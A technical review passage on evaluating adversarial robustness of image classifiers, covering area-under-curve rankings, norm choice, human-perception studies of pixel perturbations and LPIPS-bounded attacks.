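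Adding a new model to the pool can therefore lower the scores of the others but can't change their order. AttackBench's score for attacks doesn't have this property. The DOI values still need careful interpretation. Under L0, the score of C9, the model trained for three norms, rises from 60.8% with 4,000 queries to 64.6% with 12,000. A longer attack can only shrink C9's distances, but the score rises because the extra queries shrank the frontier's distances even more.

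Apart from such shifts, the ranking hardly depends on the number of queries. It is the same at all three query limits in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, and in the other two only models with close scores swap ranks.

### Curves that cross

Several earlier results had shown that a ranking at one ε may not hold at another. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* found that TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, beat ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.05 but did worse at 0.15. Risse and colleagues proved that, for any two separate sets of budgets, it is possible to construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second.

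Scionis and colleagues ranked their 30 defences with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places. Under L∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two.

Some of this movement means little. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the 12,000-query ensemble leaves C5, C19 and C4 with 70.4%, 70.3% and 70.1%, so three images separate the three of them, and a slight change of ε could reorder them. But some pairs reverse a wide gap. In the next table, the model with the lower accuracy at the standard budget has the higher DOI:

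| Models | Norm and ε | Robust accuracy at ε | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| C9 and C19 | L2, 0.5 | 58.9% and 70.3% | 60.4% and 59.5% |
| C6 and C4 | L∞, 8/255 | 66.7% and 67.9% | 87.7% and 83.8% |
| C17 and C20 | L∞, 8/255 | 62.6% and 64.7% | 81.7% and 79.5% |

C19 was adversarially trained for L∞ with extra generated images. At ε = 0.5 it leads C9 by more than 11 points, but C9 overtakes it at a larger budget and ends with a slightly larger mean distance. A comparison at the standard budget therefore omits C9's advantage at large perturbations, while the DOI makes the two models look almost equal even though they differ considerably at most budgets.

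Scionis and colleagues report only one L∞ pair whose curves cross beyond the standard budget, I1 and I3 on ImageNet. The other two pairs in the table suggest there are more. C6 has lower accuracy than C4 at 8/255 but a larger area, so it must be more accurate at some other budgets, most likely larger ones.

### Robustness to other norms

The rankings change even more from one norm to another. These are the DOI ranks of seven of the 20 CIFAR-10 models:

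| Model | Trained for | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | L∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C10 | L∞ | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| C12 | L∞ | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| C11 | L2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C8 | L1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C16 | L0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| C9 | L1, L2 and L∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

C6 is the most robust model under L∞ but ranks in the bottom half under every other norm. Its L2 rank makes it look weaker than it is, because the models in places 6 to 16 all score between 54% and 61%. At the standard L2 budget, C6 classifies 62.7% of images correctly, compared with 77.1% for the best model. The gap is much larger under L1, where C6's accuracy at the standard budget is 7.8%, compared with 51.7% for C8.

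The budgets explain much of this. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attack change every value in the image, but none by more than 0.031. An L1 budget of 12 lets it change a dozen values from 0 to 1. Training only on faint changes to the whole image never exposes a model to such large changes in a few values. This explanation also fits the earlier finding in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* that L∞ training protects to some extent against L2 attacks, which can spread their changes more widely than L1 attacks.

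C10 and C11 give the clearest comparison, since both have the same network design and come from the same researchers. C10 had L∞ training and C11 had L2 training:

| Robust accuracy at the standard budget | C10 (L∞) | C11 (L2) |
|---|---|---|
| L1, 12 | 4.4% | 43.6% |
| L2, 0.5 | 65.3% | 77.1% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 57.4% | 44.0% |

L2 training costs C11 about 13 points under L∞ and gains it 39 under L1. A benchmark that tested only L∞ would prefer C10.

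The training norm doesn't fully determine a model's rank, though. C12 was trained only for L∞, yet it is the only one of the 20 models in the top eight under every norm. C9 was trained for three norms and ranks 15th under one of them. Risse and colleagues similarly found that a model trained only for L∞ had better L∞ and L2 curves than one whose training was meant to cover every norm. On ImageNet, where all the models were trained for L∞, three from the same research group (I4, I9 and I10) are among the top four under all four norms.

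Scionis and colleagues leave the four rankings separate. Union accuracy is one way to combine norms. It counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, so it can't be higher than the accuracy under the worst single norm. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports a union accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100 for L1, L2 and L∞ together, for a model whose accuracy under L1 alone is 28.40%. The two earlier defences in the comparison reach about 15% and 16%.

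Another way to rank defences is to divide a model's accuracy under each attack by the best accuracy any model has achieved under it. A model with 60% accuracy scores 80 if the best has 75%. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) scored 16 defences this way against nine types of attack, including Lp perturbations, colour changes and small distortions of shape, at 20 strengths. A model that does well against most attacks gets a high average score, while its minimum score shows its weakest point. The 16 defences had reasonable averages, but each did worse than random guessing against its worst attack.

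### How the area weights large perturbations

Scionis and colleagues recommend the DOI because it doesn't require anyone to choose an ε. It still involves a choice about which budgets matter, because it weights every budget equally up to the largest distance in the pool. At 8/255, C6 still classifies two thirds of the images correctly, and its score depends heavily on how much larger the perturbations must be before it misclassifies them. Perturbations that large may be plainly visible or even change what the picture shows.

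A few very robust images can therefore outweigh many fragile ones. Suppose defence A holds out to a distance of 0.6 on each of five images, and defence B holds out to 0.3 on four of them and 2.4 on the fifth:

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| DOI | 62.5% | 75% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | 100% | 20% |

B has the higher DOI even though it is the worse defence on four out of five images. Ranking by median distance would reverse their order.

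An extreme case is a CIFAR-10 classifier that labels every image "ship". It is correct on a tenth of the images, and no perturbation can change those predictions. If each failed attack counted as an L∞ distance of 1, the largest possible, the classifier's mean distance would be 0.1, or about 25/255. That could well put it at the top of the L∞ ranking.

This problem has already appeared in research on provable defences. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. The share of copies with that label gives an L2 radius within which the answer provably can't change, and many papers rank models by their average radius. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compares two classifiers on a dataset with two equally common classes. The first always gives the same answer, so it is right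 on only half the inputs. The second is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every input. With 100 copies per input, the second has a slightly larger average radius (0.756 against 0.750), but with 200 or more, the first has the larger average.

The metric also affected how people trained models. Sun and colleagues found that methods with a higher average radius did better on easy inputs and worse on hard ones than plain training with noise. They set a record average radius on CIFAR-10 with changes that included discarding hard images during training. They recommend reporting the whole distribution of radii instead of the mean. For attacks, this means reporting the robustness curve.

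There is no evidence yet that anyone has trained a model to raise its DOI. If the score became a standard target, developers could take the same shortcut, because making easy images harder to attack raises the mean distance just as much as protecting fragile ones.

Computing the area only up to a chosen budget would limit the influence of very large distances. It would again require choosing ε, but the result would depend on that choice less than accuracy at a single budget does.

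### Defences that hide their gradients

All seven methods in the attack pool use gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles therefore can't fairly test defences that mask gradients or contain parts without usable gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, for such defences. An ensemble without it could give a defence like k-winners-take-all a high DOI.

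In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) show how large the error can be. They test XGBoost, a classifier made of many decision trees, on a dataset of phishing web addresses. Their score is the average accuracy over L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.3, which is also an area under a robustness curve. The score is 0.362 under Square Attack. Under ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients by changing each input value slightly, it is 0.980, almost the same as the classifier's ordinary accuracy of 0.981.

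A decision tree's output changes only when an input value crosses a threshold, so a slight change to the input usually has no effect and ZOO estimates a slope of zero. More computation doesn't help. When Rajhans and Khawarev raised the number of steps in a version of ZOO from 20 to 200, its score for XGBoost stayed at 0.920. In the main comparison, ZOO used 980 queries per example at each budget and Square Attack used 150.

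Both attacks produce a complete curve here, but the curve from ZOO is wrong at almost every budget. Plotting a full curve reduces the risk of an unlucky choice of ε, but it doesn't correct for an unsuitable attack. Scionis and colleagues note that gradient-free attacks could be added to their pool, since the ensembles need only a distance for each image.

### What a cheap attack can settle

Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save queries when comparing a new defence, B, with a defence, A, that has already been tested with 12,000 queries per image. The researcher starts by testing B with 4,000. More queries can only find smaller perturbations, so they can only move B's curve down. If it already lies below A's curve at every budget, more queries can't make B the better defence, and the researcher can stop. In their example, under L∞, A is C6 and B is C9, and stopping early saves two thirds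 of the queries.

This argument shows that B's true robustness can't exceed A's measured curve. It doesn't prove that B is less robust than A, because A's curve is also only an upper bound. If A masks its gradients, a better attack might push A's curve below B's. Ruling that out completely would take a proof of A's robustness.

An attack that uses few queries can't show that defence B is more robust than defence A. If B's curve is above A's after 4,000 queries, the attack may just need more queries to break B. The risk of misranking the 30 defences for this reason seems small. At the standard perturbation budgets for L1, L2 and L∞, going from 4,000 to 12,000 queries never lowers robust accuracy by more than 3.2 points.

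Other models change far more. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 42 pretrained image networks using PGD at an L2 budget of 0.25, with 10 steps and then 200. They counted only images that each network classified correctly before the attack. ViT-B/16 still classified 60.1% of these correctly after 10 steps, but only 8.4% after 200. For DINO ViT-S/16, the share fell by only 2.0 points. Across all 42 networks, the share still correct after 10 steps had no relation to the later drop (a rank correlation of −0.006, where 1 would mean the same order).

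The short attack provides a useful warning sign, which Huang and colleagues call drift. Drift is the extra drop in logit margin that 10 steps achieve over a single step, divided by the drop that a linear approximation predicts. For example, if the approximation predicts a drop of 4, one step achieves 3 and 10 steps achieve 7, the drift is (7 − 3) / 4 = 1. A large drift means that the attack gained a lot by changing direction after its first step, so further steps may gain more.

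A network's median drift predicts its later drop well, with a rank correlation of 0.811. This is useful because the 200-step attack took 19 times as much computing time as the short one. Seventeen of the 42 networks lost at least 20 points under the long attack. If a researcher could run it on only 11 networks, choosing those with the largest drift would find 11 of the 17, while choosing by survival rate would find five.

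## Human tests of what pixel norms measure

Every score so far uses a norm in place of human judgment, on the assumption that people would see the original and the changed image as much the same, or at least give both the same label. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, split the assumption into two claims:

- Necessity: if two images look alike to people, the distance between them is at most ε.
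- Sufficiency: if the distance between two images is at most ε, they look alike to people.

If necessity fails, an attack that stays within the norm bound excludes changes that people would overlook. If sufficiency fails, an attack can be counted as a success even though people would also label the changed image differently from the original.

### A small shift and a faint drawing

Two images can look alike without being close in pixel norm, so a small norm is not necessary for similarity. Moving an object by one pixel is enough to show this. If a white square 16 pixels wide, on a black background in an image of CIFAR-10 size, moves one pixel to the right, one column of 16 pixels turns black and another turns white. Across three channels, 96 values change by the full range. The change has an L∞ size of 1, an L2 size of 9.8 and an L1 size of 96, which are about 32, 20 and 8 times the usual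 CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 12.

Slight rotations and shifts can also produce large pixel distances in photographs. Sharif and colleagues describe two CIFAR-10 pictures that a network misclassified after such a change, a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. In each picture, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, and the L2 distance was at least 15.83. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models trained against L∞ perturbations are still vulnerable to small rotations and shifts.

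In a low-contrast picture, a small pixel norm is not sufficient to keep the content the same. Suppose a 3 with pixel value 128/255 is drawn on a grey background of 120/255. An attacker can erase the 3 by lowering its pixels by 8/255 and draw a 7 by raising other pixels by the same amount. The picture then shows a 7 as clearly as it showed the 3, although no pixel has changed by more than the standard budget of 8/255.

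L1 and L2 can rate a harmless change to a digit as larger than the difference between two digits. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, lists an MNIST 7 and 9 that are only 19.9 apart in L1 and 3.21 apart in L2. Shifting every pixel of the 7 by 0.3 toward mid-grey leaves it easy to read but has an L1 size of 235 and an L2 size of 8.4, so both norms place the greyer copy farther from the original than the 9 is. L∞ gets the order right, with 0.3 for the greyer copy and 0.996 for the 9, because the digits' high contrast makes some pixels differ by nearly the full range. Goodfellow uses a similar comparison with random noise to argue for L∞, but adds that L0 and L1 can do better on other examples.

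### Can people still name the object?

Sharif and colleagues tested sufficiency on 399 people recruited online. Each person labeled 25 images, choosing from ten labels. Some people saw only unaltered images, some saw adversarial examples made to resemble the originals, and others saw adversarial examples made to mislead people as well as the network. Nobody saw both an original and its altered version, so memory of the original couldn't help.

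For L0, the team made the look-alike images with JSMA, the attack that changes pixels in pairs. One member made the misleading images by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible. For L2 and L∞, the team combined gradient attacks with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images. The team raised SSIM to make the look-alikes and lowered it to make the misleading images.

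The table shows how often people chose the correct label.

| Norm and dataset | Size of the change | Unaltered | Made to look similar | Made to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4.9% of pixels (similar) or 4.5% (misleading), on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 result is the most damaging. People almost never gave the hand-edited digits their original label, though the edits changed only about 35 of 784 pixels. That is close to the number JSMA needed in Papernot and colleagues' experiments. People were also nearly as confident as those who saw unaltered digits (4.19 out of 5, against about 4.5 at most in the other groups). This makes sense for handwriting, because two short strokes can turn a 3 into an 8.

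On the misleading CIFAR-10 images, average confidence fell to about 3. Many people were probably guessing because the image was degraded, rather than clearly seeing another object.

The CIFAR-10 budgets are also much larger than those used today. An L2 distance of 6 is 12 times RobustBench's budget, and an L∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues set the L2 budget themselves because they found no published limit. They accept that smaller budgets might make it impossible to fool people. They also stress that their experiment tests what changes a budget allows. An ordinary attack is designed only to fool the model, so the images it produces may still be easy for people to label.

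### When does a change become visible?

People can notice noise in a picture long before they misidentify what it shows. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured the point at which people first notice a change. They recruited 68 people and kept the 42 who passed every attention check. Participants saw photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat at 299 × 299 pixels. For each photograph, they pressed a key to strengthen a change step by step and stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different. They could return to the original at any time.

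There were ten kinds of change. Two were adversarial, from the fast gradient sign method and PGD, and the other eight were simple patterns that changed s chosen values by the same amount a. The Lp size of such a pattern is

a · s^(1/p).

This allows a test of every Lp norm at once. If changes to a photograph became visible at a fixed Lp size, any two patterns with the same s would become visible at the same a, whatever p is. On the cat, 288 red values scattered over the picture became visible at a median of 62 steps out of 255, while 288 red values around the eyes became visible at 37. On the panda, 288 scattered red values became visible at 57.5 steps, while changes to all three channels of 96 scattered pixels, also 288 values, became visible at 31. No choice of p can explain either difference.

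A pattern that changes more pixels can be harder to see. People noticed a pattern at a median of 6 steps when it covered a 101-pixel-wide square at the center of the panda picture, and at a median of 9.5 steps when it covered the whole picture. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square made the smaller pattern easier to notice.

The next table converts five of the panda medians into four norms, with pixel values from 0 to 255. The figure of 4 for the fast gradient sign method follows from the published L1 size, which averages just under 4 across the 268,203 values.

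| Change | Values changed | L∞ | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered red values | 288 | 57.5 | 16,560 | 976 | 380 |
| Scattered pixels, all channels | 288 | 31 | 8,928 | 526 | 205 |
| Central square | 30,603 | 6 | 183,618 | 1,050 | 188 |
| Whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 | 2,547,929 | 4,920 | 613 |
| Fast gradient sign | nearly all | 4 | 1,068,581 | 2,070 | 258 |
| Largest divided by smallest | | 14 | 285 | 9.4 | 3.3 |

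A norm that matched perception would give the same number in every row, because all five changes are equally visible. L1 is too large for faint changes to the whole picture, and L∞ doesn't depend on how many values change. L3 falls between these extremes and varies least. Sen and colleagues also found that L3 was the best approximation when they pooled all ten kinds of change and left out trials in which people never noticed anything. It is still a poor approximation, since the L3 sizes of equally visible changes to one photograph differ by a factor of three. Attacks rarely use norms like L3, although *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) examines values of p between the usual ones.

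Three other measures did no better than L3:

- Earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one image's histogram of pixel values into the other's
- SSIM
- The distance between two images' features in the last hidden layer of Inception V3, an image classifier

On the macaw, for example, the median feature distance when the change became visible was 1.8 for scattered red values and 13.6 for PGD. This comparison is biased against deep features, because the PGD attack targeted the network that produced them and was bound to disturb them. Sen and colleagues did not test distances trained on human judgments, such as LPIPS.

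The median participant noticed the fast gradient sign perturbation on the panda at about 4/255, which is RobustBench's L∞ budget for ImageNet. Someone who can't flip back to the original would probably need a larger change to notice it.

Few researchers had checked whether pixel norms match human perception. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match perception.

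### Visibility at the usual budgets

More recent studies asked people whether an image had been altered, and got very different answers at the same ε. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, had 330 people each judge ten bird photographs in five versions, one clean and the others attacked at L∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People missed most of the smallest changes but spotted a majority at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka suggest that an attack at 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as truly successful.

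Their design probably made detection easier than it would be in practice. The instructions included an example at 8/255, and each photograph appeared several times. Four fifths of the images were perturbed, so a habit of answering "perturbed" would also raise the detection rate.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports much lower rates for M-Attack-V2, an attack on models that take both images and text. People sorted 50 images, half of them perturbed. They identified 27.4% of the perturbed ones at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

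A second test in the same paper compared four attacks, all with an L∞ limit of 16/255. Ten people each looked at 40 images and picked the 20 that seemed most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from an attack called AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA and about 30% from each of two versions of M-Attack. The instructions said that half the images were clean, but all 40 were adversarial. Because each person had to pick half the images, the average had to be 50%, so the percentages show only how the attacks compare with each other. Still, the gap between 84% and 30% is large for perturbations with the same L∞ limit.

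### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

Visible noise matters little in a benchmark if people still recognize the object. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether people can do so at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Their best model, which tops RobustBench's L∞ ranking with 73.71% robust accuracy, misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack.

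Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these 2,629 images and then the originals, marking each answer as low or high confidence. OpenAI's GPT-4, which can take images as input, also labelled the attacked versions. On average, the three people were right on about 64% of the attacked images, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the originals. GPT-4 was right on 44% of the attacked images.

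To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assume that people would label the other 7,371 attacked images correctly. This gives

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%.

The estimate is rough. People might well mislabel some of the 7,371 images, which would lower it. The three raters also mislabelled some of the original images, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. The model misclassifies 6.32% of unmodified images, so it would have got roughly 630 of the 2,629 wrong without any attack. The figure also doesn't measure how well people would do against an attack designed to fool them, because AutoAttack targets the network.

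Bartoldson and colleagues also counted the images that no longer fit their labels. They called an image valid if two of the four raters, including GPT-4, labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. For instance, the attack had given a horse the features of a dog. The remaining invalid images did not clearly show anything.

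Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar limit from separate evidence. They trained many models and fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack from a model's size and the amount and quality of its training data. For an unlimited model with unlimited, perfect data, the predicted robust accuracy levels off near 90%. The close match with the human estimate may be partly luck, because their two main formulas have limiting losses of 0.48 and 0.52, which they convert to accuracies of 89.8% and 86.8%. Both figures are also extrapolations far beyond any model trained so far.

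*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) informally reports the same effect on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. The attacks targeted a defence that combines predictions from several layers of a network and several image resolutions. Within a perturbation limit of 8/255, one attack changed the model's answer from house to road and another from sea to mountain. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly agreed with the model's new answers. This is weak evidence because it rests on two selected images and a short list of choices, but it fits the larger study.

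Class changes like these should become more common as models improve. A perturbation that fools an undefended network usually looks like meaningless noise. Most such noise doesn't fool a robust network, so an attack has to change features that matter more, some of which people may also rely on. Earlier experiments that Bartoldson and colleagues cite support this, as images made by attacking a robust network fooled people more easily.

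### 100% robust accuracy as a target

Suppose that a test image is labeled "horse" and that some image within 8/255 of it looks like a dog to everyone. A model counts as robust on this test image only if it labels the dog-like image "horse". A perfect score at this budget would therefore require a model to give some images labels that people reject.

Bartoldson and colleagues' conclusion that perfect robustness is impossible is too strong as a mathematical claim. If no two test images with different labels lie within 16/255 of each other, a function could assign each test image's label to every point within 8/255 of it. That function would score 100% but still be wrong about the dog-like picture.

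The highest score a model could reach while agreeing with people is uncertain. The 727 invalid images came from attacks on one model, and other attacks might find invalid neighbours for more of the test images, which would lower this maximum. A larger group of raters might recognise some of the 727, which would raise it.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark. This raises robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% for their model and to an estimated 96.46% for people. But their model had misclassified every image they removed, so its score could only go up. A fair comparison with another model would require checking that model's attacked images for invalid ones too.

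Invalid images account for only 7.3 of the 26.3 points between the model and a perfect score. Raters could still recognise the object in the images that make up the other 19 points, so most of the gap reflects real mistakes by the model. Invalid images matter more for ranking the leading models, because the top two on CIFAR-10 are 0.6 points apart and images with no sound label could easily decide which comes first.

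The same problem can affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that a 10-step training attack turned into something between a horse and a dog. Adversarial training would still teach the model to label it "horse". Sharif and colleagues had warned in 2018 that training with too large a perturbation budget could teach networks to label images differently from people.

### Norms as a minimum test

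One can defend norms without claiming that they match human vision. People ignore very faint changes, so a model that changes its answer because of one has a fault, whatever its other strengths. A norm can serve as a minimum test for this fault if every image within the budget keeps its label, which is a weak form of sufficiency. The test doesn't have to cover small shifts and rotations, because passing it need not imply that a model can handle them.

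A smaller ε can largely answer the objection that perturbations may change an image's class. At 1/255, Goodfellow and colleagues' original argument about 8-bit images still applies, and Redgrave and Czajka's participants rarely noticed the perturbation. The case is weaker at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where about one test image in fourteen appears to have an invalid neighbour.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls L∞ a reasonable but arbitrary choice of norm, and says the choice has little practical importance except in determining the direction of the attack. This position became harder to defend once benchmarks began ranking models at a fixed ε.

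Norms also make disputes easy to settle. Another group had reported an attack that reduced the accuracy of Fort's defence to almost zero. Fort found that each of the attack's 20 rounds started from the previous round's output, so the total change could reach 160/255 instead of the 8/255 limit. The senior author publicly acknowledged the mistake. Anyone can check such a limit by subtracting one image from the other and finding the largest difference, whereas a rule that images must "look similar" would have left room for argument.

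Mathematical proofs need this exactness even more, because a proof that no adversarial example exists must define the set of images it covers. An Lp ball is simple to define, and for a linear classifier the dual norm can be used to calculate the exact distance to the decision boundary. No comparable formula describes the set of images that people find similar to the original.

Removing the norm limit doesn't make an attack harder to notice, either. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six attacks without such a limit. Three recolour parts of the image, and three use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. In all, 346 people rated real and attacked images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). None of the six attacks passed the study's test, which required statistical evidence that the average ratings for real and attacked images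 differed by no more than 0.2. This is stricter than finding no significant difference, which can happen just because a study is too small.

Without a norm, every new attack needs its own test on people. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses human judgments as part of the search for adversarial examples and reports that the search converges in a few iterations, but few researchers could do this for thousands of images and dozens of models.

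### Claims that need a human test

The evidence hardly affects comparisons of two attacks on the same model with the same norm and budget, because both search the same set of images. AttackBench's rankings within each norm therefore still hold, but they don't show which attacks' perturbations are harder for people to notice.

A small norm doesn't establish that a perturbation is imperceptible to people. *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, therefore describes its perturbations as bounded and avoids the word "imperceptible". A pilot test with people can support a claim of imperceptibility. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), a brain-imaging study, used a simple discrimination test to confirm that people couldn't detect its perturbations at ε = 5.

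A robust model also does not necessarily categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet models disagreed. For example, one model might label a picture "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels, and each of the four models in the study matched their choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time.

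The average is about 50% by design, because exactly one of the two disagreeing models matches each answer. A single model could still have scored much higher than the others. In a simulation, a model whose predictions matched people's choices would have scored 85.5% to 87.9%, and all four models scored well below that.

This complication doesn't affect the results for 17 other robust models, which Reznik and colleagues didn't use to make the pictures. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy didn't agree with people more often. Reznik and colleagues point out that this doesn't refute the models' robustness scores, which cover only small changes to natural photographs.

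Scores that include large budgets, such as the Defense Optimality Index, are the hardest to justify. Sharif and colleagues' participants already fell to 36% accuracy on misleading CIFAR-10 images at an L∞ distance of 0.1. A defence scores higher on the index if it keeps its original answer at such distances, even when the picture no longer shows the object.

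## LPIPS as a perturbation budget

Pixel norms fit human perception poorly, so attacks could instead use a distance fitted to human judgments. The best-known is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares two images using a neural network's internal features. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) proposed LPIPS as a perturbation budget and built two attacks and a training method around it.

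### A distance between features

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced LPIPS. Each layer of an image classifier turns the picture into a grid and gives every position in the grid a list of numbers, called features. LPIPS runs both images through the same network, rescales each list to length 1, and computes

LPIPS(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σᵢ ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗᵢ − a′ₗᵢ)‖₂²

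Here aₗᵢ and a′ₗᵢ are the two images' rescaled lists at position i of layer l, and Nₗ is the number of positions in that layer. The symbol ⊙ means that each feature is multiplied by its own weight.

Suppose a position has the features 3 and 4 in one image and 4 and 3 in the other. After rescaling they become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and with weights of 1 the squared distance is 0.08. If the second image had the features 6 and 8 instead, the distance would be zero, because rescaling removes the overall strength of the response.

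To fit the weights, Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgments. People saw a small image patch and two distorted copies, and chose the copy closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, compression and the output of image-processing networks, but no adversarial perturbations. A small extra network took the two LPIPS distances and predicted which copy people would choose. Training adjusted this network and the weights w, which could not become negative, but left the classifier fixed.

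Zhang and colleagues then scored each measure by the share of people who agreed with its choice. A coin toss would score 50%, and a typical person scores 73.9% because people often disagree. L2 scored 63.2% and structural similarity (SSIM) 63.1%. AlexNet's features scored 68.9% with equal weights and 69.8% with fitted weights, so most of the improvement over L2 comes from the features themselves.

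Laidlaw and colleagues therefore leave out the fitted weights. They also take the square root of the sum, which makes their version an ordinary Euclidean distance between two long lists of features. A budget of 0.5 in their version equals 0.25 in the squared version with equal weights.

### Attacking without a simple projection

The attacker looks for an image that fools the classifier and lies within an LPIPS distance ε of the original. The network that computes LPIPS can be the classifier itself or a separate network. Laidlaw and colleagues use a separate AlexNet for testing, so that a given ε sets the same limit for every model.

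Each iteration of projected gradient descent takes the small step that most improves the attack's objective, then projects the result back into the perturbation budget. Both operations have simple formulas for L2 and L∞, but not for LPIPS, which is computed with a neural network. Laidlaw and colleagues' first attack, Perceptual PGD (PPGD), approximates both.

For the step, let g be the gradient of the attack loss, and let J be the table of slopes that gives the change in each feature per unit change in each pixel value. The best step of a given LPIPS length is proportional to

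(JᵀJ)⁻¹g.

If two pixel values have equal slopes in g, but the features react to the first at a rate of 2 and to the second at a rate of 0.5, the step changes the second value 16 times as much as the first. The attack therefore concentrates its changes where the measuring network is least sensitive. Inverting JᵀJ for a whole image would take too much computation, so PPGD solves the equations approximately with five rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which only needs products of JᵀJ with a vector.

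If the step takes the image outside the budget, PPGD uses the slope of the LPIPS distance to estimate how far to move back, and repeats this until the image is within the budget. This is Newton's method, as in DeepFool, and it usually takes two or three rounds. The result satisfies the budget but may not be the nearest point that does.

The second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), replaces the constraint with a penalty. It maximises

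margin loss − λ · max(0, LPIPS distance − ε),

so the penalty is zero inside the budget. LPA starts with λ = 0.01, multiplies it by 10 whenever a round of gradient steps ends outside the budget, and runs five rounds. If the image is still outside after the last round, LPA moves it back as PPGD does. With 40 steps per round, it takes about 600 forward and 400 backward passes, counting both networks.

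The method used to bring an image back within the budget can change the result considerably. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which moves the image in a straight line towards the original until it is within the budget. Against one defended ImageNet model, PPGD left 45.2% accuracy with the straight-line method and 28.7% with Newton's method. When the classifier itself was used to measure the perturbation, the straight-line method worked better, leaving 43.3% accuracy compared with 49.7% for Newton's method.

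### How visible were the attacks?

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their budget on people recruited online. Each person saw an original image and an attacked version in random order, for one second each with a quarter-second gap, and said whether they were the same or different. The images came from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

The study covered seven attacks, each at three budgets. Besides PPGD, LPA and the usual L∞ and L2 attacks, it included StAdv (which shifts pixels slightly), ReColorAdv (which changes colours) and an attack that changes the numbers JPEG compression stores. The last column gives each attack's success rate at the medium budget against a model trained to resist that attack.

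| Attack | Medium budget | Noticed at small, medium and large budgets | Success at medium budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 4/255 | 7%, 11%, 39% | 44.3% |
| L2 | 4.7 | 8%, 12%, 51% | 59.0% |
| JPEG | 0.125 | 6%, 16%, 51% | 25.2% |
| StAdv | 0.05 | 8%, 17%, 37% | 34.7% |
| ReColorAdv | 0.06 | 14%, 42%, 75% | 30.8% |
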